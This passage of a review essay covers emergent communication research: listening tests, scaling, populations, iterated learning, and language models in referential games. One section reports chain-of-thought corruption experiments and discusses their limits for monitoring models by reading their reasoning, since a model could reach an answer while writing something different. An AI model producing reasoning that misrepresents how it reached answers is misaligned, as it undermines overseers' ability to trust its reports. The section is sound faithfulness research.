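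Some of the 14 used correlations instead of interventions. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had agents hunt prey together, and measured listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This can give a false positive. If one hunter sends a particular symbol when it sees prey on the left, and the other sees the same prey and moves left, the symbol will predict the movement even if the second hunter never reads it.

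Other work stayed closer to the original proposal. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) reported the causal influence score. It also reported that the weights on the message input grew, which is weaker evidence. The original definition of listening requires only one message that makes a difference, so an agent that reacts to a single symbol and ignores the rest would qualify. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, made the definition stricter by counting how many alternative messages would have changed the agent's action. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared an agent's response with the responses it would have given to other messages, in a game where one agent had a fruit and the other had to choose a tool for it.

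The low number is partly reasonable because many of the papers used referential games, which hardly need such a test. But 19 is low even compared with the 45 papers that used grid worlds. The test also did not take much compute. For a channel with ten symbols, it requires running the listener's trained network ten times per game. Long messages or delayed effects make the test harder, and Lowe and colleagues suggested sampling a few messages in those cases.

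### The same question about written reasoning

Researchers now run a similar test on language models. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer. This text may help produce the answer, or the model may have reached the answer anyway and written plausible reasoning to go with it. As with the matrix games, researchers cannot tell which by reading the text, so they change it and check whether the answer changes.

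Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with three small open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They might change a 2 to a 7 in an arithmetic problem, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct in another kind of problem. They checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B, based on 21,238 continuations.

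| Questions | Accuracy before the intervention | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

A corrupted step affected the model's answer more when the questions were harder for it. The table alone doesn't prove that difficulty was the cause, because the arithmetic problems had altered numbers while the others had altered text, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Altered text led to errors in 6.5 per cent of the school arithmetic cases, and altered numbers led to errors in 64.5 per cent of cases on a harder arithmetic task, so difficulty mattered much more than the type of change. A model trained specifically to reason followed the errors less often.

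A correct answer after a corrupted step is ambiguous, however, because the model may have ignored the step, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake. A second language model sorted these cases, and the share it labelled as ignoring the step ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on its instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 agreed with each other in every case on whether the error had carried through to the answer. They also judged that many supposed corrections were cases of ignoring the step. The evidence that errors carry through more often on harder questions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure for how often models ignore their reasoning.

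*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows that written reasoning can also mislead a model on problems it can easily solve without that reasoning. Two versions of a model solved 99 and 98 per cent of the problems with no reasoning supplied. For 10 of the problems that both versions solved, a recorded chain of thought ended in a wrong answer. When that flawed reasoning was supplied, the wrong answer came back on all 10. This need not contradict Jia and Mu's result, since a model has more opportunity to recover from a single bad step than from a longer piece of flawed reasoning. But 10 problems are too few to estimate how often flawed reasoning misleads a model in this way.

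### Where the comparison breaks down

In a matrix game, the sender and the listener are separate networks, and only the message passes between them. In a chain of thought, the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and it has access to the original question throughout. It can also use its internal calculations from earlier words, which may contain information that the words do not express. Extra text lets the model do more computation even if the content is irrelevant, much as a channel can add useful capacity to an agent that doesn't communicate.

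Interventions on written reasoning are also less complete. Lowe and colleagues could test every message because there were only four, six or ten, but nobody can test every possible paragraph of reasoning. The result therefore depends on which mistakes the experimenter inserts, and a model may react to a mistake partly because it would never have written that sentence.

In the matrix games, the agents' messages predicted their actions even though their partners ignored the messages, so an onlooker could have learned something from reading them. This suggests a limit to Jia and Mu's argument about monitoring models by reading their reasoning, as some researchers propose. They argue that if a model ignores its own reasoning, the text carries no signal for a monitor. Reasoning that has no effect on the answer might still be informative, but it would be a less dependable guide, since the model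 could reach the same answer while writing something different.

Researchers studying emergent communication and those studying language models' reasoning may have arrived at similar tests independently, because changing a suspected cause while holding other things fixed is a standard method throughout science. In their discussion of related work, Jia and Mu call a 2023 language model study by Lanham and colleagues the closest to their method, and they mention no research on emergent communication. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also follows Lanham and colleagues in replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake.

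## Small models, larger populations and the attempt to scale

Weak scaling is another proposed reason for the decline. Language models improved steadily as researchers made them larger, while emergent communication experiments stayed small. Bailey and colleagues ran the code published with the studies they reviewed and estimated that most of the interesting recent results came from models with fewer than 6 million parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. Most of the senders were smaller than MobileViT-S, an image network of 5.6 million parameters designed to run on phones. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2022, has 530 billion parameters, almost 90,000 times 6 million.

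The inputs were small too. In 18 of the 34 studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, the agents received only lists of attributes, not images. Almost all the agents that used multi-symbol messages were built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer behind large language models.

### Why larger experiments were hard

A language model learns by predicting the next word in existing text. Training reduces its average error,

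$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the word $w_t$ that actually comes next. The text supplies the right answer for every word, and that answer never changes. Under these conditions, a larger model with more data reliably does better.

In a communication game, the sender's weights $\theta$ and the receiver's weights $\phi$ together determine the expected reward, $J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}[R]$. The best $\theta$ depends on $\phi$, which changes during training. If the receiver starts to treat symbol 7 as "dog", a sender that uses 7 for cars starts to earn less reward, although the sender has not changed. Neural networks learn best when their examples come from a stable source, and in the worst case a changing source makes them forget what they have learned.

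Rewards are rare early in training, and a harder game makes them even rarer. With 1,024 candidates, a receiver that guesses is right about once in 1,000 rounds.

Results did not accumulate well either. Each run starts from nothing and produces its own language, and researchers had no common collection of these languages to study until *ELCC* (2024) introduced one. According to the paper, anyone who wanted to compare systems had to rewrite them or find outdated versions of Python to run poorly documented code. It found no reports of large-scale comparisons.

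Agents also master a simple game quickly, and once a pair wins 97 per cent of its rounds, more training or a larger network can add little. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) trained pairs that communicated successfully after about 6,000 steps. When training continued to 300,000 steps, the pairs' codes became slightly less regular.

### More pictures, more candidates and more agents

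Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, made the most direct attempt to enlarge the experiments. They complained that the field's settings had "barely evolved for twenty years", citing two simulations, from 2002 and 2019, that both described objects with eight binary digits.

"Emergent Communication at Scale" (Chaabouni et al., 2022) increased the size of the dataset, the number of candidate images and the number of agents. The agents trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet or about 170,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. The receiver chose from up to 1,024 candidates, when studies rarely used more than a dozen distractors. The largest population had 50 senders and 50 receivers. Dessì and colleagues had already used ImageNet with 128 candidates, but with only one pair of agents.

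The study did not scale up the agents themselves. A fixed, pretrained network processed the images, and based on the published layer sizes, each sender had about 1.3 million trainable weights and each receiver had fewer than 2 million. The study therefore provides little evidence about how larger agents would behave.

Training became unstable when the game got harder. With 20 candidates, pairs reached an average training accuracy of 98.9 per cent, but with 1,024 they reached only 76.0 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. Chaabouni and colleagues fixed this by keeping a slowly changing copy of the sender, with weights $\bar\theta$ updated at each step:

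$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\theta + 0.01\,\theta$$

Chaabouni and colleagues penalised the sender when its symbol probabilities moved away from those of its copy, so its code changed more gradually. Accuracy with 1,024 candidates rose to 98.3 per cent. At least this obstacle to scaling had a standard solution in reinforcement learning, although according to Chaabouni and colleagues, nobody had tried it in emergent communication.

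Agents developed better codes when they trained on harder games, with more candidate images to choose from. Those trained with 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7 per cent on new ImageNet photographs when choosing from 16, but scored 87.4, 93.3 and 96.1 per cent respectively when choosing from 1,024. The usual small tests could not have detected this difference. The codes from harder games were also more useful for other tasks. When new receivers had to name the person in a picture from the sender's message alone, their accuracy rose from 15.5 per cent for codes learned with 16 candidates to 44.0 per cent for codes learned with 1,024.

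The codes still did not generalise well to new kinds of images. Agents trained on ImageNet scored 96 per cent on ImageNet images but 37 per cent on faces. Two pairs of agents whose ImageNet scores differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point scored 28 and 68 per cent on faces.

Larger populations gave no consistent benefit. The table shows accuracy on new images with 1,024 candidates.

| Training | Faces | ImageNet |
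|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Best of those ten pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| Population of 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Population of 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Population of 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The second row is the fairer baseline, because training ten pairs together takes about as much computation as training ten separately and keeping the best. Even this baseline is too easy a comparison for 50 pairs. Training 50 pairs together on ImageNet took 272 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 6 for a single pair, so the same time would have been enough to train about 43 separate pairs and keep the best.

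Populations were more accurate on both sets of images when senders sometimes copied the most successful member of a small group, but on ImageNet the best single pair was still more accurate.

The result was surprising because in experiments with people, larger communities create more systematic languages. Nicole Fitzgerald's *To Populate Is To Regulate* (2019) had also reported preliminary evidence that codes from a population represented images better than codes from a single pair. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), Mathieu Rita and colleagues attributed the result to the use of identical agents. When they gave agents different learning abilities, the results conflicted less with the human evidence. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) describes the experimental results as mixed and notes that codes often become more structured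 only if researchers add something else, such as diversity or imitation.

### Iterated learning and new listeners

Some researchers replaced agents instead of adding them. In iterated learning, patterns that are hard to learn tend to get lost as a language passes from one generation to the next, so the language should become more regular.

*Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) describes a version of iterated learning for neural networks. Each generation starts with a new speaker and a new listener, both with random weights. The speaker first trains for a fixed time on messages from its predecessor. The two agents then play the game together, and the speaker's messages are used to train the next generation's speaker.

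In a related study, *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), fixed pairs never settled on a compositional code. With iterated learning, topographic similarity kept rising over the generations for two of the input formats. But because training was so slow, the researchers reported only one run per condition, and chance may have affected the result.

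In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), Yi Ren, Simon Kirby and colleagues also found that iterated learning led to compositional codes. Bailey and colleagues describe an early version from 2019, in which replacing both agents worked better than replacing only the listener. Topographic similarity also correlated strongly with success on unseen objects, a relationship that later studies often failed to find.

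Li and Bowling used a simpler setup, keeping one speaker throughout and replacing its listener every 6,000 steps, so the speaker had to teach its code to 50 listeners in turn. The speaker described 32 objects, which combined eight colours and four shapes, in messages of two symbols. They expected a population of listeners with different amounts of experience to work even better, because replacing only one of them at a time would disturb the speaker less. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

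| Listeners | Replacement | Final topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0.51 |
| 1 | Every 6,000 steps | 0.59 |
| 2 | One at a time | 0.57 |
| 10 | One at a time | 0.56 |
| 10 | All at once | 0.59 |

Replacing the only listener produced more structured codes than staggering replacements across a population of ten, and new listeners learned these codes faster. The greater disruption seems to have helped. Success fell to 20 per cent, the level of guessing, when the only listener was new, but only to about 82 per cent with ten listeners, because the other nine still understood the old code.

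Li and Bowling's explanation depends on a bonus in the training objective for varying the messages. When success collapses, the speaker loses little by experimenting and may find a code that the newcomer learns more easily. It loses more by experimenting when nine listeners still reward the old code. The speaker's messages did become more varied after each abrupt replacement, which supports this explanation. But with half the bonus, the benefit was too small to see, so the benefit may depend on the training settings. The improvement was also modest on a scale where a perfectly regular code would score 1.

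Chaabouni and colleagues repeated the single-listener experiment with faces and 1,024 candidates. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 89.0 to 92.2 per cent, and noise in the images reduced accuracy by only about half as much as before. But new listeners did not learn the codes faster, though the method was originally meant to make codes easier to teach. These listeners had to learn harder or different tasks from the code, so this was not an exact replication. Still, it shows that an effect measured very precisely with 32 objects may not carry over to a larger game.

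### Why trained pairs fail with strangers

Two agents can also communicate perfectly with each other but fail with everyone else. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game that has no messages. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

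Two agents that train together will normally settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Nothing distinguishes them, so another pair will probably settle on a different lever. If agents from two such pairs meet, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers who think about the problem should both pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method that randomly relabels the interchangeable options for each player. An agent then cannot rely on a habit such as "always pull the third lever", so it learns to pull the only lever with a reward of 0.9.

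Symbols are harder because usually none of them stands out. Ten symbols can name ten objects in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways, and each code works perfectly for a pair that shares it. Two codes chosen at random agree on an average of one object in ten, so strangers do no better than chance. They have to agree on a code after they meet, or use signals that strangers can interpret without prior agreement.

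Cope and Schoots tried the first approach in 2021. In their game, a teacher and a student looked at the same series of numbers while the teacher sent a symbol for each one. The teacher then saw a number hidden from the student and had to communicate it using the code it had just taught. Agents that always train together can ignore the lesson, because they can store a fixed code in their weights. To prevent this, Cope and Schoots either replaced some symbols at random during a lesson or shuffled the meanings of all the symbols before each lesson. Both methods improved communication between agents that had not trained together. But the teacher had to go through every number before the test, which would be impractical in a world with thousands of things to talk about.

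### Larger populations in 2026

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Jooyeon Kim used signals that can resemble what they stand for. The sender drew 20 straight strokes, and the receiver chose from ten pictures, one from each category, so a random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time. The two agents saw different pictures from the same category, such as two handwritten sevens. Kim trained 16 separate groups for each group size, then tested senders from one group with receivers from another.

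| Pictures | Success with strangers, groups of one | Success with strangers, largest groups | Success within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) | 95% |
| Small photographs | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) | 60% |

An agent in a group of one practised only with itself. As groups grew, agents' drawings became more like reference sketches made to resemble the pictures, and agents whose drawings were closer to those references communicated better with strangers. The number of training rounds grew roughly in proportion to group size, although the number of possible partnerships grew with the square of that size. This suggests that agents were not learning a separate code for each partner. When many senders shared one receiver, or many receivers shared one sender, success with strangers improved much more slowly. Giving each agent a larger network brought no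 comparable gain.

Kim's results do not contradict the earlier finding that population size made little difference. Chaabouni and colleagues tested agents on new pictures with partners from their own population, while Kim tested them with partners from other populations, where a private code is a much greater handicap. The drawings also gave separate groups something in common to converge on, whereas a larger population would not by itself make two groups choose the same arbitrary symbol. The sketches still looked very abstract to people.

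*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* returned to arbitrary symbols. Maxime Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on everyday pictures. Each agent used a single network to speak and listen, and listeners also learned to imitate the symbols they heard. Success fell slightly as the population grew, from 99.0 to 97.4 to 95.9 per cent. In all three populations, two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol 91 or 92 per cent of the time.

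In a separate comparison with ten agents, Toquebiau and colleagues made half permanent speakers and half permanent listeners. The agents still succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but two speakers chose the same symbol in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent when every agent both spoke and listened. The listeners had learned each speaker's private language. Splitting the roles may be another reason why earlier populations brought so little benefit, since Chaabouni and colleagues also used separate senders and receivers.

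The test with 1,000 agents was less demanding than it sounds. Each scene contained only one distractor, and in populations of ten, about four symbols accounted for 95 per cent of messages. When agents had to identify a face among ten candidates, a population of ten needed about 36 symbols and agreed 83 per cent of the time. The study also measured agreement only within a population, so it does not show that two populations could understand each other.

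### Did not scale, or was not scaled?

To show that emergent communication does not scale, researchers would have to enlarge the experiments and find little or no improvement. They have enlarged some parts of the experiments but not others. More candidates led to better codes once training was stable. Larger populations mostly failed to bring the expected improvement until researchers changed how agents learned or tested them with partners they had not trained with. Larger agents remain mostly untested. In a 2020 study cited by Bailey and colleagues, Resnick and colleagues expected networks above a certain size to memorise everything and stop developing compositional codes, but they found a minimum size for such codes and no maximum.

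Lack of computing power does not fully explain why researchers kept experiments small. Chaabouni and colleagues' main comparison of different numbers of candidates, using images of faces, took about 400 hours of processor time, or one day on 16 graphics processors. They considered this medium-sized by the standards of research on vision or language, so researchers could have tried larger games earlier.

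Larger agents, however, would also need richer tasks. Even with 1,024 candidates, a message needs only 10 bits to identify the right one, and small agents already chose correctly about 96 per cent of the time. The criticism is therefore fair of the hope that these games would lead to general intelligence. Nobody had found a game in which agents kept gaining broader abilities as researchers added computing power, the way language models did when trained on text.

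This criticism is less fair to researchers who wanted to know what makes a code regular or easy to learn. Bailey and colleagues point out that their experiments can run on an ordinary desktop computer, so groups without expensive hardware can do valid research. They acknowledge that low cost doesn't show that the questions are worth asking. But low cost does allow better statistics. Li and Bowling could run each condition 1,000 times and detect small differences that would not show up in a single expensive run.

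The findings of such work may hold only in tiny games, as the experiment with new listeners showed. Researchers can often check this without a large budget. Chaabouni and colleagues released their code, and training one pair on ImageNet took 6 to 11 hours on a single graphics processor.

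## What language models replaced and what they left open

Jakob Foerster, the lead organiser of the first workshop, described the field's most ambitious hope in a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL. Foerster had started a doctorate with the intuition that interaction between intelligent agents drives intelligence, and that language is the highest form of that interaction. The hope was that communication would take agents from playing Atari games to discussing things, and eventually to abstract thought. Foerster still considered language crucial for abstract reasoning, but said that training large models on human text had turned out to be "a faster way" to reach roughly human ability on simple reasoning tasks.

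Foerster's 2016 paper gives little sign of this ambition. In the interview, Foerster said it was all about "down to earth things" such as solving practical problems. A paper like this can solve its stated problem even if the hope behind it fails, so the published record doesn't fully show what the founders wanted.

Foerster did not think the original idea was wrong. People acquired their abilities through biological and cultural evolution, and text records some of the results, so a model can learn these from text without repeating that evolution. Going far beyond human ability might still require systems that train on their own data and learn from each other. Foerster wanted researchers to start with language models and "ask those same questions again". Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou had described a similar shift in their December 2022 tutorial, but as a change of emphasis within a growing field.

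### Did language models cause the decline?

In mid-2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The number of emergent communication papers peaked that year and then fell. GPT-3, unlike ChatGPT, came early enough to explain most of the decline. Researchers need a year or two to finish old projects and publish new ones, so the effect of a model from 2020 should appear in the counts for 2021 and 2022.

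The end of the workshops and the exhaustion of the standard experiments could also explain the decline. Each explanation makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Language models drew researchers away | Papers decline one to three years after GPT-3, and researchers who leave take up language models | Conference papers fell most in 2022 and 2023, and several leading researchers moved to language models |
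| The workshops ended | Papers fall after a year without a workshop and recover after the 2022 workshop | Conference papers fell in 2022, and fell again in 2023 |
| The standard experiments wore out | Complaints come before the decline, and new versions of the experiments teach researchers little | Complaints began by 2018, but several new versions gave clear results |

The workshop explanation is the weakest. If workshop papers usually grew into conference papers, the 15 papers from the 2022 workshop should have raised the conference count in 2023. The six conference papers from the first half of 2024 could be a late effect of that workshop, but it is at least as likely that the workshops stopped because fewer people wanted to run them.

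Exhaustion explains why some researchers were ready to leave. By the end of 2020 they knew that agents could win with meaningless codes, that messages could go unused and that compositionality scores did not predict generalisation. The simplest version of the game may have been exhausted, but the method was not, because researchers had hardly tried some obvious changes. Chaabouni and colleagues learned a good deal in 2022 just by giving the receiver more candidates, and in 2026 Toquebiau and colleagues found that letting every agent both speak and listen made a population share one code.

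The rise of language models fits the timing of the decline best, although a delay chosen after the fact would also fit other events of 2020, including the pandemic. Two other observations support this explanation. Several unrelated machine-learning topics shrank in the same years, which suggests a cause outside the field. Also, much of the from-scratch work that continued in 2025 and 2026 is about the structure of language, which would make sense if language models had mainly taken over the aims that text could serve. If the end of the workshops had caused the decline, it would have hurt every aim equally. The evidence about which work continued comes from only a handful of papers, and a count of papers by aim and year would be a better test.

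Most likely, language models caused most of the fall in 2022 and 2023, and did so easily because the standard experiments had become less rewarding.

### What became of the four aims

Language models have come much closer to general intelligence than any agents trained from scratch. Lazaridou and Baroni argued in 2020 that an agent cannot learn to interact from passive exposure to data. Language models now hold conversations and complete tasks together, so the argument was wrong about what text could contribute. But these models are not a clean test of the argument, because developers also train them on people's judgements of their answers, which is a form of interaction. The models learned most of their language from text, but it is harder to say how much of their skill in using language came from the later training.

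Language models also achieved the second aim, which was to build agents that can talk with people. The founders had tried to make the agents' invented codes more like English, but training on English from the start made this unnecessary.

Language models made communication between machines easier in some cases but not others. Two agents built on such models can coordinate in English without being trained together. But a small device may be unable to run a large model, and its owner may not want it to. Foerster joked in the interview about not wanting a robot vacuum cleaner that could build a dirty bomb. Foerster expected protocols learned from scratch to remain necessary where communication is noisy or uses a lot of resources and nobody knows in advance what the devices should tell each other. Language models might still help train such devices, for example by generating practice environments.

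The scientific aim, explaining how language first arose, is the one that language models cannot simply take over, because they learn from sentences that already exist. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* argues that researchers can attribute most of the similarities between people and language models to the models' training on human data. For example, a language model may use short words for common things just because its training data does. If an agent trained from scratch does the same, something in its situation must have caused it, since the agent had no human language to copy.

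One example is word length. Human languages tend to have short words for common meanings, but Chaabouni and colleagues' agents gave common meanings long messages until the researchers penalised length. In a 2020 study, Rita and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by combining a "lazy" sender, which was penalised for long messages, with an "impatient" receiver, which tried to guess the meaning as early as possible. Languages also tend to use either fixed word order or case endings to show who did what to whom, and Lian and colleagues found in 2023 that neural agents developed this trade-off without any added bias. Together, the two results suggest that short words for common meanings depend on pressure to save effort, while the trade-off between word order and case endings might arise from learning and communicating alone.

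Language models also made an old question more pressing. They learn a surprising amount about the world from patterns in text, including which colours are similar and how places relate to each other. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, point out that nobody has explained how human language came to contain this structure. They propose that a community's language works like a representation in a single brain, in that it develops to make its members' experiences more predictable. In their model,

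$$p(\{x_k\},\{z_k\},m)=p(m)\prod_k p(z_k\mid m)\,p(x_k\mid z_k)$$

where $x_k$ is what person $k$ perceives, $z_k$ is that person's internal representation of it, and $m$ is the shared word. No individual has access to everyone's perceptions, so the group has to find a good word through conversation.

A naming game shows how it could do this. Two agents look at the same object, and the speaker proposes a name $m_S$. The listener, which would have used $m_L$, accepts the proposal with probability

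$$\gamma=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(z_L\mid m_S)}{P(z_L\mid m_L)}\right)$$

where $z_L$ is the listener's own representation of the object. If the speaker's name fits at least as well as the listener's, the listener always accepts it. If it fits a third as well, the listener accepts it one time in three. The agents then swap roles. Taniguchi's group showed that this procedure is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution. The agents need no reward, but both must already know which object they are talking about, which is exactly what a referential game hides from the receiver. Whether real conversation works this way is an open question, as Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge.

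### Using invented codes to train language systems

Some researchers tried to make emergent languages useful for processing human ones. In 2020, Yaoyiran Li and colleagues trained agents on a picture game, then reused the networks in a translation system trained on only 500 or 1,000 example sentences. Across four language pairs, the system scored 59 to 197 per cent higher than a recurrent network that had not been trained on the game. The relative gains were probably so large because the baseline was very weak, since 500 sentences are far too few to learn to translate well.

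In 2022, Yao and colleagues transferred the messages instead of the networks. They trained a language model on 2 million symbols of invented messages before training it on 2 million symbols of a human language. This lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 24.6 per cent across ten languages. Their translation-based measure of invented languages predicted the benefit well, with a correlation of 0.83 for Hebrew, compared with 0.003 for topographic similarity.

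This is some of the best evidence that invented codes share useful structure with human languages. But GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion symbols of text, 150,000 times as many as the models in this test. Training on invented messages could help with languages that have very little written text, but there was no reason to expect it to work as well as training on large amounts of English.

At the 2022 workshop, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues proposed the opposite order. They would start with a model already trained on text and then fine-tune it through a communication game, so that it also learned from using language to achieve something. The organisers of the 2024 workshop on language games made a similar proposal.

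### Language models in the referential game

Researchers have also done what Foerster suggested and put language models into the old games. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave two copies of Meta's Llama 3 an artificial language for describing one, two or three identical shapes. With three possible shapes and three colours, there were 27 meanings, 15 of which started with random words such as "watopo". The model learned the words from a list in its prompt, and its weights stayed fixed. The agents took turns as sender and receiver, and whenever a sender produced a new word for a meaning, that word replaced the old one in the sender's list.

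The receiver picked correctly from four candidates about 70 per cent of the time in the first round and about 75 per cent later, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The small improvement after the first round was not statistically significant, but the words became more regular. In the most regular language, words ending in "pepi" described two copies of a shape and words ending in "pitite" described three. However, the language had partly stopped distinguishing colours. "Ginupepi" meant two copies of the second shape, whether they were blue, orange or green.

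Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed languages through six chains of eight generations. New agents learned the later languages much more easily, as people do in similar experiments. But words got longer, and the share of meanings with a distinct word fell from 71 to 52 per cent. The researchers selected for regularity by always passing on the more regular of the two agents' vocabularies, but topographic similarity still did not rise significantly from one generation to the next.

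*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) ran the same experiment with people. Fifteen pairs of people improved from 52 per cent success in the first round to 80 per cent in the last. Another 15 people played with the model and succeeded 66 per cent of the time. In the people's languages, 84 per cent of the words were distinct, compared with 62 per cent in the models' languages, and the words were shorter. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones, which suggests that the model adapted more than its partners did. Nine of the 15 people who played with the model thought their partner was a person, but this is weak evidence that the model seemed human, because the researchers had told them they were playing with a person.

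The comparison is uneven because the model had the word list in its prompt, while people had to remember it. After the learning stage, people reproduced 10 per cent of the words exactly and the model reproduced 45 per cent. In Kirby's account of iterated learning, a language becomes regular because its learners have limited memory, and the model had almost no such limit.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) studied the role of memory in *From Signals to Structure*. Two copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 200 rounds with eight objects and four candidates per round. In one version, each agent saw only its last 20 rounds. In another, each could also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words. The table shows success in the last 50 rounds, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

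| Possible messages | Runs | Last 20 rounds only | With a notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 64 | 3 | 58% | 76% |

With eight objects and eight messages, a perfect code uses every message. If the sender gives two objects the same message early on, the agents have to converge on the one message still free, which they rarely did. Runs therefore tended to go either fairly well or badly. With 25 messages, the sender could fix the overlap by giving one of the two objects any unused message.

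With 64 messages, agents did no better when shown their last 40 rounds instead of 20, but agents that kept a notebook did well even when shown only the last 10. These comparisons come from single runs, but they suggest that writing down what they had learned helped agents more than seeing more examples.

The agents mostly memorised what each whole message stood for rather than building messages from reusable parts. Most senders used six or fewer messages for the eight objects, so some objects shared a message, and receivers relied on the set of candidates to work out which object the sender meant. These agents were more capable than those in the original photograph game, but they still took the same shortcut that game had allowed.

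### When two different models agree on a code

Two copies of the same model may communicate successfully because they process messages in similar ways. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* tried to rule this out by pairing models from different companies, with GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. There were 4,096 possible objects, each a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and 4,096 possible messages, each a string of 12 binary symbols. The letters had no meaning in English. The models' weights stayed fixed while a separate program improved each agent's prompt by testing new versions.

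With the improved instructions, the receiver picked the right object from eight candidates 91 per cent of the time, on objects the pair had never used. With the original instructions it scored 33 per cent. A receiver that does not know the code can still score 59 per cent by using repeated letters to rule out candidates, so that is a fairer baseline than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

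In a second game, a simple letter-by-letter code did not fit into the messages, so the agents had to treat each object as one number. With 20 candidates, the pair scored only 11 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The receiver scored 97 per cent when the researchers gave it the sender's rule, so it could use the code but had not been able to discover it. Some runs succeeded after changes to the memory and training procedure.

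Using different models does not fully remove the problem of shared habits. By default, the program used the same third model, Claude Opus 4.8, to rewrite both agents' instructions. In the first game, it gave both agents the same code, which numbered the eight letters in the listed order and wrote the numbers in binary. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to assign eight such numbers to eight letters, so two independent writers choosing at random would almost never agree. A different rewriting model also produced this code. It is an obvious choice for any model that has learned about binary numbers from text, much as the lever with the 0.9 reward stands out in Hu and colleagues' coordination game. A version without any memory during training reached only 45 per cent, so the agents still needed experience of playing together. But unlike agents trained from scratch, they could choose a familiar convention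 instead of having to build one.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of shared habits. In one part of the study, agents described pictures in their own codes, which were hard for outsiders to follow. Even when the sender did not share its code, receivers built on the same model often identified the right picture, and did much better than receivers built on a different model.

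### Short messages need a reason

People who talk about the same thing repeatedly tend to shorten their descriptions. "The one that looks like an orange dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call a temporary agreement between two partners on what to call something a conceptual pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models form these pacts. Pairs of GPT-5 agents described abstract shapes to each other from a board of 20 pieces, swapping roles after each success. The researchers compared the agents' games with recordings of 42 human pairs playing the same game.

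The agents completed 95 per cent of rounds successfully and people almost 100 per cent. People needed 3.9 turns per success in the first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, and late in the game they used about 30 per cent as many content words as at the start. The agents needed about two turns per success throughout and still used about 90 per cent as many content words late in the game. Turns averaged about 59 words for agents and seven for people.

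To find out whether partners had influenced each other's wording, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching rounds in which members of different pairs described the same shape. Any shared wording in these artificial pairs must come from the task or from general habits. Among people, real pairs shared far more wording than artificial ones. Among agents, 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

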